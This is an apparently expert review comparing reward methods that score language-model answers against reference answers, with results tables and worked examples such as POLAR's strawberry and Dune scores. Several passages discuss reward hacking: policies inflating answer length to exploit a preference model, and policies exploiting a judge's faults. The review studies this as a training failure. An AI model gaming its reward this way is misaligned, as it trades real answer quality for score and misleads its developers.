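VeriFree never scores the policy's own answers, so it cannot reward an answer that is better than the reference. Reasoning that leads to a better answer makes the reference less likely and earns a lower reward. If the reference is wrong, training discourages correct reasoning.

### Extracting parts that a program can check

Most words in a reference are incidental, so Jiang and colleagues' own method, RLVRR, keeps only the parts an answer seems to need. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer should cover and picks keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. GPT-4o-mini also writes short Python functions that check style, such as length and formatting, and gives each function a weight.

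The content score compares the sequence of keywords in the reference, $K^m_{\tau^*}$, with the sequence in the candidate, $K^m_\tau$, for each of the $M$ key points:

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K^m_{\tau^*} \text{ and } K^m_\tau}{\max\big(|K^m_{\tau^*}|,\, |K^m_\tau|\big)}$$

The style score is the weighted sum of the checks the candidate passes, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

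In the egg example, the key points might be the time, with the keyword "six minutes", and the cooling, with the keyword "cold water". A copy of the reference scores 1 for content. The sixteen-minute answer has only the second keyword and scores 0.5. The answer with advice on large eggs has both and scores 1, so it ties with the copy. A candidate that wrote "six minutes" twice would get only half the credit for that point.

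Jiang and colleagues trained policies on 10,000 prompts with each of several rewards. The averages in the table below cover five benchmarks of open-ended tasks. The rubric judge is a language model that checks answers against a list of criteria.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 |
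| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Absolute preference model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

A BLEU reward again improved a policy that had not been instruction-tuned, but SFT on the same prompts improved it more. Chang and colleagues had found that BLEU did better than SFT for the same two Qwen models, so which method does better seems to depend on the choice of prompts and references.

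RLVRR scored highest for both policies, though it beat SFT trained on ten times as much data by only 0.6 and 1.3 points. About three-quarters of its lead over the absolute preference model came from two benchmarks, IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions. IFEval includes many length and format requirements that a program can check, and RLVRR's style functions make similar checks. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges general quality, its lead over that model was 0.8 to 1.6 points. RLVRR also used three references for each prompt, which Jiang and colleagues found to help.

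Its great advantage is that scoring takes little compute. Once GPT-4o-mini has prepared the keywords and checks, scoring an answer takes only text matching and a few small programs. Training this way took 0.71% more compute than training with random rewards.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

Keywords can show that an answer mentions cold water but not that it gives sound advice. A rubric states each requirement as a sentence and leaves a language model to judge whether an answer meets it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model reads a question with its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. During training, a judge model sees the criteria and the candidate. If it checks each criterion separately, the reward is

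$$r(x, \tau) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, \tau)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes have a weight of 0.9. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall.

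They also trained policies with a judge that directly rated each answer from 1 to 10, either with or without the reference beside it. This lets readers separate the benefit of the reference from that of the rubric. The policies, all based on Qwen2.5-7B, were trained on 3,500 medical prompts and tested on 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Judge's method | Without a reference | With a reference |
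|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Adding either the reference or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. The benefits overlap, presumably because the judge can learn from either one what a good answer should contain. Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric method is significantly better than direct rating with a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below rubrics that a model wrote from the reference. SFT on expert answers scored 20.4%.

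HealthBench favours this kind of training because it grades answers with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without rubrics, the advantage over directly rating answers alongside a reference was small.

A checklist can work without a reference if the prompt states all the requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the answer must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and consist of three bullet points. An answer that meets two of these requirements scores 2/3. Training with such checklists raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points. But a medical question doesn't contain the facts that a good answer needs, so the checklist's author has to know them or take them from a reference.

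With a rubric, an answer can outscore a copy of the reference if the rubric includes a criterion the reference doesn't meet. Suppose a reference meets an essential and an important criterion but misses an optional one. A copy scores $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$, and an answer that meets all three scores 1. But a model that writes criteria from a reference is less likely to include what the reference left out, and an improvement that no criterion covers doesn't raise the score.

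### Showing the reference to a judge

The judge can also use the reference when choosing between two answers. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two sets of instructions for this in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. With RefMatch, the judge chooses the answer that is more similar to the reference. With RefEval, it chooses the answer that follows the user's instruction better, and uses the reference to check facts and to see what a successful answer looks like.

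The researchers tested RefMatch and RefEval on 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and 11 weaker models acted as judges. Without a reference, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time. RefMatch raised this to 77.7% and RefEval to 79.1%. Two older prompts that supplied a reference with less guidance on how to use it reached 74.0% and 74.8%, so the instructions mattered about as much as the reference.

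Judging by similarity therefore worked well for the weaker judges but lowered the score of a stronger one. When GPT-4o judged answers with references it had written itself, it scored 86.8% with no reference, 87.6% with RefEval and 84.6% with RefMatch. Its own references gave it no new information, and choosing by resemblance seems to have replaced some of its better judgement. This is the most direct evidence here for treating a reference as an aid to judgement, though it comes from a single model.

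Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train policies. They first fine-tuned each policy on references from DeepSeek-V3. The policy then wrote five answers to each prompt and compared every pair itself. The researchers trained it on the best and worst answers with direct preference optimisation. The table compares this way of choosing the best and worst answers with others.

| How answers were ranked | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
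|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only, no ranking | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Policy as judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Policy as judge, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM, an absolute preference model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

The policies scored 2.3 to 5.6 points higher when they judged with the reference than without it. Both gained clearly on coding and mathematics. The Llama policy also gained considerably on creative tasks, but the Qwen policy gained less there.

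References improved a judge's agreement with people even when the model that wrote them was no stronger than the judge, though sometimes only slightly. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, agreement was 83.2% without a reference, 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 85.0% with references from the much smaller Mistral-Nemo-12B, and 83.4% with references from Tulu-2-7B. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as the judge, agreement rose from 71.0% without a reference to 73.1% with Tulu's references and 73.5% with GPT-4o's.

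In training, which model wrote the references mattered much more on one of the two benchmarks. With references from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, the Llama policy's final AlpacaEval score was 44.4 instead of 73.1, while its Arena-Hard score hardly changed (58.3 instead of 58.7). Most of the AlpacaEval gap was already there after SFT, when the scores were 28.7 and 53.9. The choice of writer therefore mattered mainly because the policy had learned to imitate the references before it used them for judging.

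A RefEval judge can prefer an answer over a copy of the reference if the answer is better, for instance because it corrects a mistake. But the judge's instructions describe the reference as "effective and factually correct" and discourage content that goes beyond it. A judge that follows them closely would mark down the advice about large eggs.

### Rewarding answers that beat the reference

NatureSelect, a company that develops AI companions, made surpassing the reference the goal. In *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a judge model compares the policy's reply with a reference reply, and the reward for empathy is

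$$r(x, \tau^*, \tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge rates } \tau \text{ above } \tau^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reply that copies the reference earns no reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately used replies that it had graded 3 out of 5. If the references were excellent, the policy might almost never beat them, and it can't learn from a reward that is always zero. The researchers also removed prompts on which the policy could already reliably beat the reference.

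If a judge recognises the advice on large eggs as an improvement, the three answers to the egg question score as follows.

| Answer | Simplified BLEU | RLVRR, content only | Beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Sixteen minutes | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Six minutes, with advice on large eggs | 0.62 | 1.0 | 1 |

The last column puts the best answer first but makes no distinction between a sound answer and a ruined egg.

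Zhang and colleagues also tested whether comparing answers with a reference protects against reward hacking. Instead of the Echo-N1 judge, they used WorldPM-72B, an absolute preference model they had fine-tuned on their own data. When the reward was WorldPM's raw score, the policy began to inflate the length of its answers after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was WorldPM's estimated probability that an answer beat the reference, length inflation began at about 4,000. Replacing that probability with a simple win or loss also delayed it.

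The references in this test may have contributed less than the result suggests. If WorldPM derives the probability from the difference between two separate scores, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the reference's score is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cannot change which of two answers scores higher. An answer that WorldPM overrates because of its length still scores higher. The reference only changes the size of the reward. With a reference at 2, raw scores of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.998, so an answer that already beats the reference gains little from further padding, which alone could explain the delay.

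Echo-N1's own judge takes both replies as input and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training with this judge produced no sudden jump in reward, even though it matched fewer of the held-out preference labels than WorldPM did (93.3% against 98.0%). Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in training.

The finished model succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the Qwen3-32B model it started from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the references and scored these conversations. The result also combines the effects of fine-tuning, two rewards and the references.

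### Where POLAR fits

A reward for resembling the reference has a ceiling, and reaching it is safe if the reference is good. The policy that scores highest on BLEU, for example, copies the reference. A reward for beating the reference has no such ceiling. Once the policy writes better answers than the reference, the score depends only on the judge's preferences, and the policy can start to exploit the judge's faults as it would those of an absolute preference model.

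POLAR scores resemblance, using a much richer measure than BLEU or keywords, although its fine-tuning on human rankings moves it somewhat towards judgement. Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the broadest described here, didn't include POLAR, and the scores from the separate experiments aren't comparable. The table therefore compares how the methods work.

| Method | What it compares | Training for the grader | Cost per score | Does surpassing the reference pay? |
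|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | Candidate and reference, by a learned measure of closeness | Up to 3.6 trillion tokens, then 150,000 ranked prompts | One pass of a network with 1.8 or 7 billion parameters | Its training included no such case |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | None | Counting words, up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model | No, a copy has the highest score |
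| PrefBERT | Candidate and reference, by a learned rating | 19,000 rated answers | One pass of a network with 150 million parameters | Hardly, as a copy should already score near 1 |
| VeriFree and RLPR | The reference and what the policy expects to write | None | One pass of the policy over the reference | No, a better answer makes the reference less likely |
| RLVRR | Keywords and features of style | None, but a language model prepares each prompt | Text matching and short programs | It can tie with a copy |
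| Direct rating beside a reference | Candidate and reference, by a judge's rating | None | One call to a judge model | Only if the judge gives a copy less than full marks |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Candidate and criteria drawn from the reference | None, but a language model writes each rubric | One call to a judge model, or one per criterion | Yes, if a criterion covers something the reference lacks |
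| RefEval | Two candidates, with the reference in view | None beyond the policy's own SFT | Ten comparisons for every five answers | Sometimes, but the instructions discourage additions |
| Echo-N1 | Quality of the candidate and of the reference | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on preference pairs | One written judgement by a language model | Yes, and a copy earns nothing |

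## The case for scoring quality without a reference

Every method in the table above needs a reference or a written standard for each prompt, except judges that compare two answers. An absolute preference model needs neither once it is trained. Its defenders can argue that this makes new prompts easy to add and lets the model work where no reference exists. They also have several answers to its main weakness, the shortage of good comparisons.

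### What a million references cost

Dou and colleagues list the need for references as a limitation of POLAR because "generating and curating references requires substantial resources". If a team had a million prompts and an expert needed ten minutes to write each reference, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people working full time for a year. Comparisons for training a reward model that doesn't use references are expensive too, but the team pays for them once, and the model can then score answers to any number of new prompts. POLAR needs comparisons for its fine-tuning and then a reference for every new prompt.

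A strong language model can write the references instead, as in POLAR's own experiments. A million references of 500 tokens each come to half a billion tokens, a tiny amount next to the 3.6 trillion in POLAR's pre-training corpus. Checking them is harder. If 2% are wrong, the policy earns reward for approaching a bad answer on 20,000 prompts. Finding those prompts means reading all million references, which would take eight people a year at one minute each. A wrong label in a preference dataset usually does less damage because training averages it with many others, but averaging doesn't help if annotators keep making the same mistake.

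A team whose policy is already among the strongest models also has no better model to write its references. It must either pay experts to write them or use references little better than the policy's own answers.

### Uses that reference-dependent models cannot serve

Reward models are also useful after training. When a user asks a new question, a system can generate several answers and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. POLAR needs a reference to do this, and a developer who had a good one could send it to the user instead. POLAR could use the other candidates as references, but that would tend to select the most typical answer, which may not be the best.

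Most public tests of reward models don't supply references either. For this reason, *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) left POLAR out when comparing reward models on two such tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Anyone who wants to compare POLAR with other reward models on these tests has to add references, and the result will depend partly on how good those references are.

An absolute preference model can also give its highest score to an answer that is better than any example its developers have. But such an answer may be unlike any that annotators compared, so its score may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-8B chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew in best-of-n sampling on MBPP, a basic programming benchmark. More candidates raise the chance of getting an excellent answer, but also of getting a bad one that the reward model overrates.

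### Easing the shortage of comparisons

One response to the shortage is to collect far more comparisons. WorldPM was trained on 15 million pairs from forums serving many different communities, then fine-tuned on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. For the second generation of Skywork models, people and AI systems curated the comparisons together. The 40 million samples that Dou and colleagues attribute to Skywork-Reward-8B probably belong to this later generation.

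Another response is to learn from answers that nobody has compared. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a generative reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and two answers and writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. Its standard of quality is stored in its weights, as in an absolute preference model, though it isn't strictly one because it always compares two answers.

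GRAM first learns to write two different answers to the same prompt, which requires no labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre-train}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tau_A, \tau_B \mid x)\big]$$

The idea is that a model that has learned what varied answers to a prompt look like will need fewer labels to learn which are better. A second stage then trains it on labelled comparisons. In this stage, Wang and colleagues use label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If A is the preferred answer and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are the network's raw scores for the two verdicts, the loss becomes

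$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. The second term penalises a wide gap, which makes the model less likely to become overconfident about individual labels. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model gives the labelled verdict a probability of 90%.

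On the public test RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter GRAM was 11.0 points more accurate than an absolute preference model trained on the same labels, and 5.1 points more accurate than an ordinary generative one. But the "unlabelled" answers used in pre-training came from the same collection of 400,000 labelled comparisons, with the labels hidden. The experiment supports the pre-training task but doesn't show how much a large supply of truly unlabelled answers would add.

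During reinforcement learning, GRAM scores a single answer by comparing it with the policy's own most likely answer. The reward is the probability that the new answer is better, averaged over both orders of presentation. The comparison answer doesn't have to come from an outside author, and the policy isn't supposed to imitate it. A copy would get a reward of about 0.5, and a better answer would get more.

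GRAM-R², from the same research group, adds written reasons to the verdicts. Its training has four steps:

1. A separate language model learns to justify verdicts from 40,500 comparisons with human-written feedback. It receives two answers and the verdict, and writes an argument for that verdict.
2. This model writes reasons for a million labelled comparisons that lack them. The reward model trains on these, learning to give its reasons before its verdict.
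3. The reward model judges pairs of unlabelled answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers keep the 500,000 verdicts it is most confident about, add reasons from the first model, and retrain the reward model on the enlarged collection. They do this three times with new pairs.
4. The reward model trains on the human-written feedback from the first step.

For each verdict in the second step, Wang and colleagues sampled four arguments and kept the one whose likelihood increased most when the verdict and answers were given. This filters out stock phrases that would fit almost any comparison. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each reward model predicted correctly.

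| Reward model | Parameters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute preference model, a million labels | 8 billion | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| Generative model without reasons, a million labels | 8 billion | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| GRAM | 14 billion | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| RM-R1, a generative model with reasons | 32 billion | 83.9 | 78.8 |
| GRAM-R² | 8 billion | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| GRAM-R², majority of 16 verdicts | 8 billion | 86.1 | 81.6 |

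In their introduction, Wang and colleagues report gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points on RM-Bench, comparing the last row with the first two. Unlike those two models, GRAM-R² also learned from the human-written feedback, so the unlabelled answers can't account for all of the gains. Accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million training examples. GRAM scored below even the plain absolute preference model, which suggests that its pre-training was no substitute for a large set of labels.

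GRAM-R² also did better as a reward. Wang and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy that initially won 4.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a standard model's answers. Training with the absolute preference model raised this to 10.2%, GRAM to 12.2% and GRAM-R² to 15.6%. A separate reward model rated the answers during training. Its ratings soon began to fall for the policies trained with the other reward models, even as those models' own scores kept rising, but they continued to improve for the policy trained with GRAM-R².

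These methods make better use of labels, but they don't necessarily need fewer than POLAR does. GRAM-R² used more than a million labelled comparisons, while POLAR's fine-tuning used 150,000 ranked prompts.

### Rewards from comparisons within a batch

Generative reward models are good at choosing between answers, but they lose much of this advantage when developers turn their verdicts into scores. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the usual score, which is the probability the model assigns to its verdict. A model that reasons first has often nearly settled on a verdict before stating it, so the probability indicates little about how much better the answer is.

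RRC avoids these probabilities by having the policy write several answers to each prompt and comparing them with one another. The reward is the number of comparisons an answer wins, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$r(x, \tau_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \succ \tau_j]$$

An answer that beats all the others in a group of eight has seven wins. To reduce noise, the reward model can judge each pair several times and take the majority verdict. If the verdicts form a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, RRC accepts the verdicts with the clearest majorities first and reverses any that would contradict them.

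Wang and colleagues say that win counts also reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is doubtful, because any consistent ranking of eight answers without ties gives them 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, whether the best answer is far ahead or barely ahead. A second version of RRC instead counts wins against "anchor" answers from a fixed policy. Two answers of similar quality will then often beat the same anchors and get the same reward.

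The researchers trained the reward models on only 40,500 comparisons. The table shows the results for a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy that reasons before it answers.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Absolute preference model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
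| Wins within the batch | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the batch, majority of 8 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of 8 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Win counts did better than either kind of score on all four benchmarks. Anchors improved the results slightly further, though they don't always save computation as intended. With 16 answers, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while comparing each answer with eight anchors takes 128.

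Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, compare each pair of answers separately on three to five criteria. They give more weight to a criterion if it separates the current answers clearly and doesn't duplicate another. An answer earns more reward the closer it is to the best results in the batch on every criterion and the further it is from the worst. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and several others, and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

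| Reward | Average score | Judge calls per batch of 8 | Judge tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 63.0 | 112 | 2.00 billion |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 62.2 | 28 | 0.52 billion |
| RRC, wins within the batch | 61.8 | 28 | 0.58 billion |
| Best method that scores answers separately with fixed weights | 56.1 | 8 | 0.07 billion |

When Shen and colleagues scored each answer separately and fed those scores into MatrixReward's formula, the average was 57.9, so most of MatrixReward's advantage came from comparing answers directly. Two other 2026 methods that hold tournaments within a batch, ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO, scored 58.6 and 57.8. About 90% of MatrixReward's lead over the last row came from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge in both training and testing, so the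 policy may partly have learned what that judge prefers in a comparison.

MatrixReward compares answers without a reference, but it uses criteria that a language model wrote for each prompt after seeing four scored answers from UltraFeedback. RRC's batch comparisons don't need this preparation.

Rewards based only on the batch can reinforce wrong answers, which a good reference can correct. If all eight answers to the egg question give the wrong time, an exact-match check gives each of them zero and the policy learns nothing. Win counts still rank one of them first, and training makes that answer more likely.

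### Auditing one standard or a million examples

Defenders of absolute preference models can also argue that a standard learned from many comparisons is easier to examine and dispute as a whole. An auditor could write a thousand pairs of answers that differ only in length and count how often the model scores the longer one higher. If the bias is too strong, the developers can change the training data and repeat the test.

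With a million references, the same bias is spread across all of them. Each long reference may seem reasonable for its own prompt, even if together they train the policy to write too much. To correct the bias, the team would have to rewrite a large share of the references.

But an auditor can measure the references in bulk too, for instance by checking their average length or what share of them are refusals. Anyone can also read the references and challenge them, whereas a preference model's standard is hidden in its weights. Testing that model with pairs of answers reveals only the biases the auditor thought to look for.

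Labels also hide annotators' choices, because a label records only the verdict, not any disagreement behind it. The million labelled comparisons behind GRAM-R² came from six public collections. For its human-written feedback, two people had commented on each comparison, and GPT-4o merged their comments into one before training, so an auditor of the finished model can't tell where the two disagreed.

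An auditor can read the reasons that GRAM-R² writes, but that doesn't necessarily solve this problem. GRAM-R² learned most of them from a model that was given the verdict and instructed to justify it, so they may be good arguments for a preference without being the annotators' reasons for it.

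## Does the score follow quality or resemblance?

Dou and colleagues, who developed POLAR, describe its score in two ways. Their NeurIPS slides present it as a measure of the relative distance between two policies, with no absolute good or bad. In the paper, they write that POLAR uses several criteria "rather than merely relying on semantic similarity" to the reference. The two descriptions agree when good answers resemble the reference and bad ones don't, but diverge when a good answer looks quite unlike the reference or the reference itself is poor.

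### How well closeness alone predicts human choices

Dou and colleagues tested two scorers that were not trained on their 150,000 human rankings. One was the smaller POLAR model straight after pre-training. The other used Text-Embedding-3-Large, an OpenAI model that turns text into a vector, and scored each candidate by how similar its vector was to the reference's. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

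They used the preference test described earlier, with the top-ranked answer as the reference and the next two as candidates. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of three 1.8-billion-parameter networks that did learn from the rankings.

| Category | Embeddings | Pre-training only | Rankings only, no reference | Rankings only, with reference | Pre-training and rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
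| Harmlessness | 66.1 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Chat | 71.1 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| STEM | 72.9 | 66.7 | 59.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| Closed and open QA | 57.1 | 70.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 80.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.1 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| Coding | 47.1 | 59.2 | 54.0 | 57.9 | 65.8 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 65.5 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 74.0 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained network "fails to achieve meaningful performance" without the rankings. That is too harsh, since the network beat the absolute preference model of the same size, which was trained on all 150,000 rankings. But the embeddings did almost as well as the network, so much of its success may come from the test's use of the best of three answers as the reference. The better of the other two answers tends to be more like the best one.

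Embeddings did especially well in the two categories that the paper's abstract highlights. In both, they beat Skywork-27B scoring without a reference by about three-quarters as much as POLAR-1.8B did. The comparison is approximate because the embedding test seems to have used a different number of questions. Embeddings scored 77.8% on reasoning, which isn't possible with the 13 questions that the other scores imply.

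Dou and colleagues say POLAR beats embeddings because it compares policies, while embeddings capture only surface similarity. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The pre-trained network is the purest policy discriminator of the five scorers, but it beat the embeddings by only 0.8 points. The other 7.7 points of POLAR's lead appeared only after fine-tuning on the rankings. Pre-training added just 1.4 points to a network that already had the rankings and the reference.

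On ordinary answers, most of POLAR's ability to judge quality seems to come from human rankings. Pre-training must contribute something else, because it raised the trained policy's benchmark average by 3.15 points at this size. The training experiment can't show whether recognising authors is enough by itself, since every POLAR model in it was also trained on the rankings. Dou and colleagues didn't train a policy using the pre-trained checkpoint or embeddings as the reward.

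### Two correct answers to one question

The paper and InternLM's repository both show how POLAR-7B scores answers to the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" (three). The paper's reference answer is a single sentence that gives the number, while the repository's also goes through the word letter by letter. The candidate answers are nearly the same in both, except that the ones with reasoning have their numbers written as words in the repository.

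| Candidate | Score with the short reference | Score with the reasoned reference |
|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.690 | −6.707 |
| Reasoned, correct | −6.476 | −2.006 |
| Reasoned, counts two but answers three | −9.289 | −7.105 |
| Reasoned, counts three but answers two | −9.562 | −7.133 |
| Reasoned, counts two and answers two | −10.937 | −8.469 |
| Short, wrong | −9.523 | −10.820 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because POLAR's zero point shifts with the reference. With the short reference, the short correct answer scores 7.17 points higher than the reasoned one. If that difference is read as Bradley-Terry log-odds, the short answer has a probability above 0.999 of being better. With the reasoned reference, it scores 4.70 points lower and the probability drops below 0.01. Both answers are correct under either reference, so these extreme probabilities come almost entirely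 from the style of the reference.

Correctness still affects the order. Both correct answers score above all the faulty ones in each column, though sometimes by a small margin. With the reasoned reference, the short correct answer scores only 0.40 points above one that counts two r's and then answers three, a gap that corresponds to a probability of 0.60.

A difference in style can lower the score more than a mistake does. The paper includes a short paraphrase of its reference answer, which scores −1.341. That is 5.1 points above the correct reasoned answer. The correct reasoned answer is 4.5 points above the reasoned answer with the wrong count and the wrong result.

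This behaviour is reasonable in one respect, since a developer who supplies a one-line reference may well want one-line answers, and Dou and colleagues designed POLAR to take such preferences from the reference. But in their training runs, the style of a reference was largely a matter of chance, because they picked the model that wrote it at random from four, two of which, OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models. Two similar questions could therefore have references in very different styles. The policy isn't given the references, so it can't adapt its style to each one and can only learn what scores well on average.

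A difference between model versions probably didn't cause the reversal, because the scores in the paper and the repository are within 0.005 points of each other on another published example. The change from "3" to "three" might explain a little of it. One question isn't enough to tell how often such reversals happen, and this one was short enough for style to make up most of the difference between two correct answers.

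The example also doesn't show whether POLAR has learned how to spell "strawberry". Both references give the right number, so the correct candidates also match the reference. A network without any information about spelling could have ranked the short answers correctly by checking whether their numbers matched the one in the reference.

### A different joke about *Dune*

The other published example has no single right answer. The prompt asks for one short, witty sentence summarising the first book of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which is set on a desert planet. The joke in the reference answer is that a royal teenager finds life to be a beach without the ocean. Dou and colleagues scored six candidates.

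| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 0.467 |
| A different joke, comparing the plot to *Game of Thrones* | −6.918 |
| The reference with magic and dark wizards in place of spice and sandworms | −7.711 |
| Witty but much too long | −8.429 |
| Short and accurate but not witty | −8.648 |
| Short and witty but covering several *Dune* books | −10.359 |

The different joke shares none of its 17 words with the reference, while the version with wizards shares 14 of 17, so any count of shared words would rank the wizard version far higher. POLAR scores the different joke 0.79 points higher, a preference probability of 0.69, so its score must depend on something besides wording. The model could be comparing the facts in the two texts, or it could have learned in training that *Dune* has no wizards.

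But the copy leads the different joke by 7.4 points, more than nine times that margin. Many readers would find the two jokes about equally good, and a measure of quality should then score them about the same. The version with wizards also scores above the accurate summary that lacks wit. The prompt asked for wit, so the higher score could reflect quality, but it could just as well reflect the joke borrowed from the reference.

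Using the *Game of Thrones* joke as the reference would help separate these explanations. If the beach joke then fell about 7 points behind, the original gap would have come from resemblance. Neither the paper nor the repository includes this test.

### Answers better than the reference

In every example that Dou and colleagues or InternLM published, a copy of the reference scores highest, partly because its wording matches exactly. In the strawberry example, a paraphrase with the same meaning as the reference scores 2.0 points less than a copy. An improved answer would have to make up for its different wording to outscore the copy.

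Nothing in the pre-training objective strictly rules this out. Suppose half the models in a large pool are strong and write an excellent answer 50% of the time, a good one 40% and a poor one 10%. The other half are weak, with 10%, 30% and 60%. If the reference is merely good, the chance that a strong model wrote it is $0.4/(0.4+0.3) = 0.57$. The ideal score compares how often the reference's author would give each kind of answer with how often the pool as a whole would:

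$$\log\frac{0.57 \times 0.5 + 0.43 \times 0.1}{0.30} = +0.09 \;\text{ (excellent)}, \qquad \log\frac{0.57 \times 0.4 + 0.43 \times 0.3}{0.35} = +0.02 \;\text{ (good)}$$

A poor answer gets −0.11. An excellent answer therefore scores higher than another good one, because it is stronger evidence of a strong author. But this calculation ignores wording, and a long run of identical words is far better evidence of shared authorship than similar quality is. Fine-tuning doesn't correct for this, because its data included no candidate that people had ranked above the reference.

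The high score for copies may matter little during training, because a policy that can't see the reference will hardly ever reproduce it. Training depends on how POLAR orders the answers the policy writes. If a policy's attempts at an essay all score between −9 and −6, the policy can still improve as long as the better essays score higher. But some improvements, such as adding a worked explanation to a bare result, also make an answer less like the reference and may lower its score. In the strawberry example, the reasoned answer includes such an explanation and scores well below the paraphrase.

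Experiments with policies weaker than the models that wrote their references can't show whether this becomes a problem. Shi and colleagues trained policies with references from DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard. The policies they trained with RefEval reached at most 73.1 and 74.1, so on average they could still improve a lot by moving towards the references. Dou and colleagues give no benchmark scores for the four models that wrote POLAR's references, so their results don't show whether any policy surpassed those models. A reward such as Echo-N1's, which is given only for beating the reference, is meant for that stage.

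### Several references, or one from another prompt

With several references for a prompt, no single style has to represent every good answer. The table shows each candidate's average strawberry score across the short and reasoned references, to illustrate how much this might help.

| Candidate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short, correct | −3.01 |
| Reasoned, correct | −4.24 |
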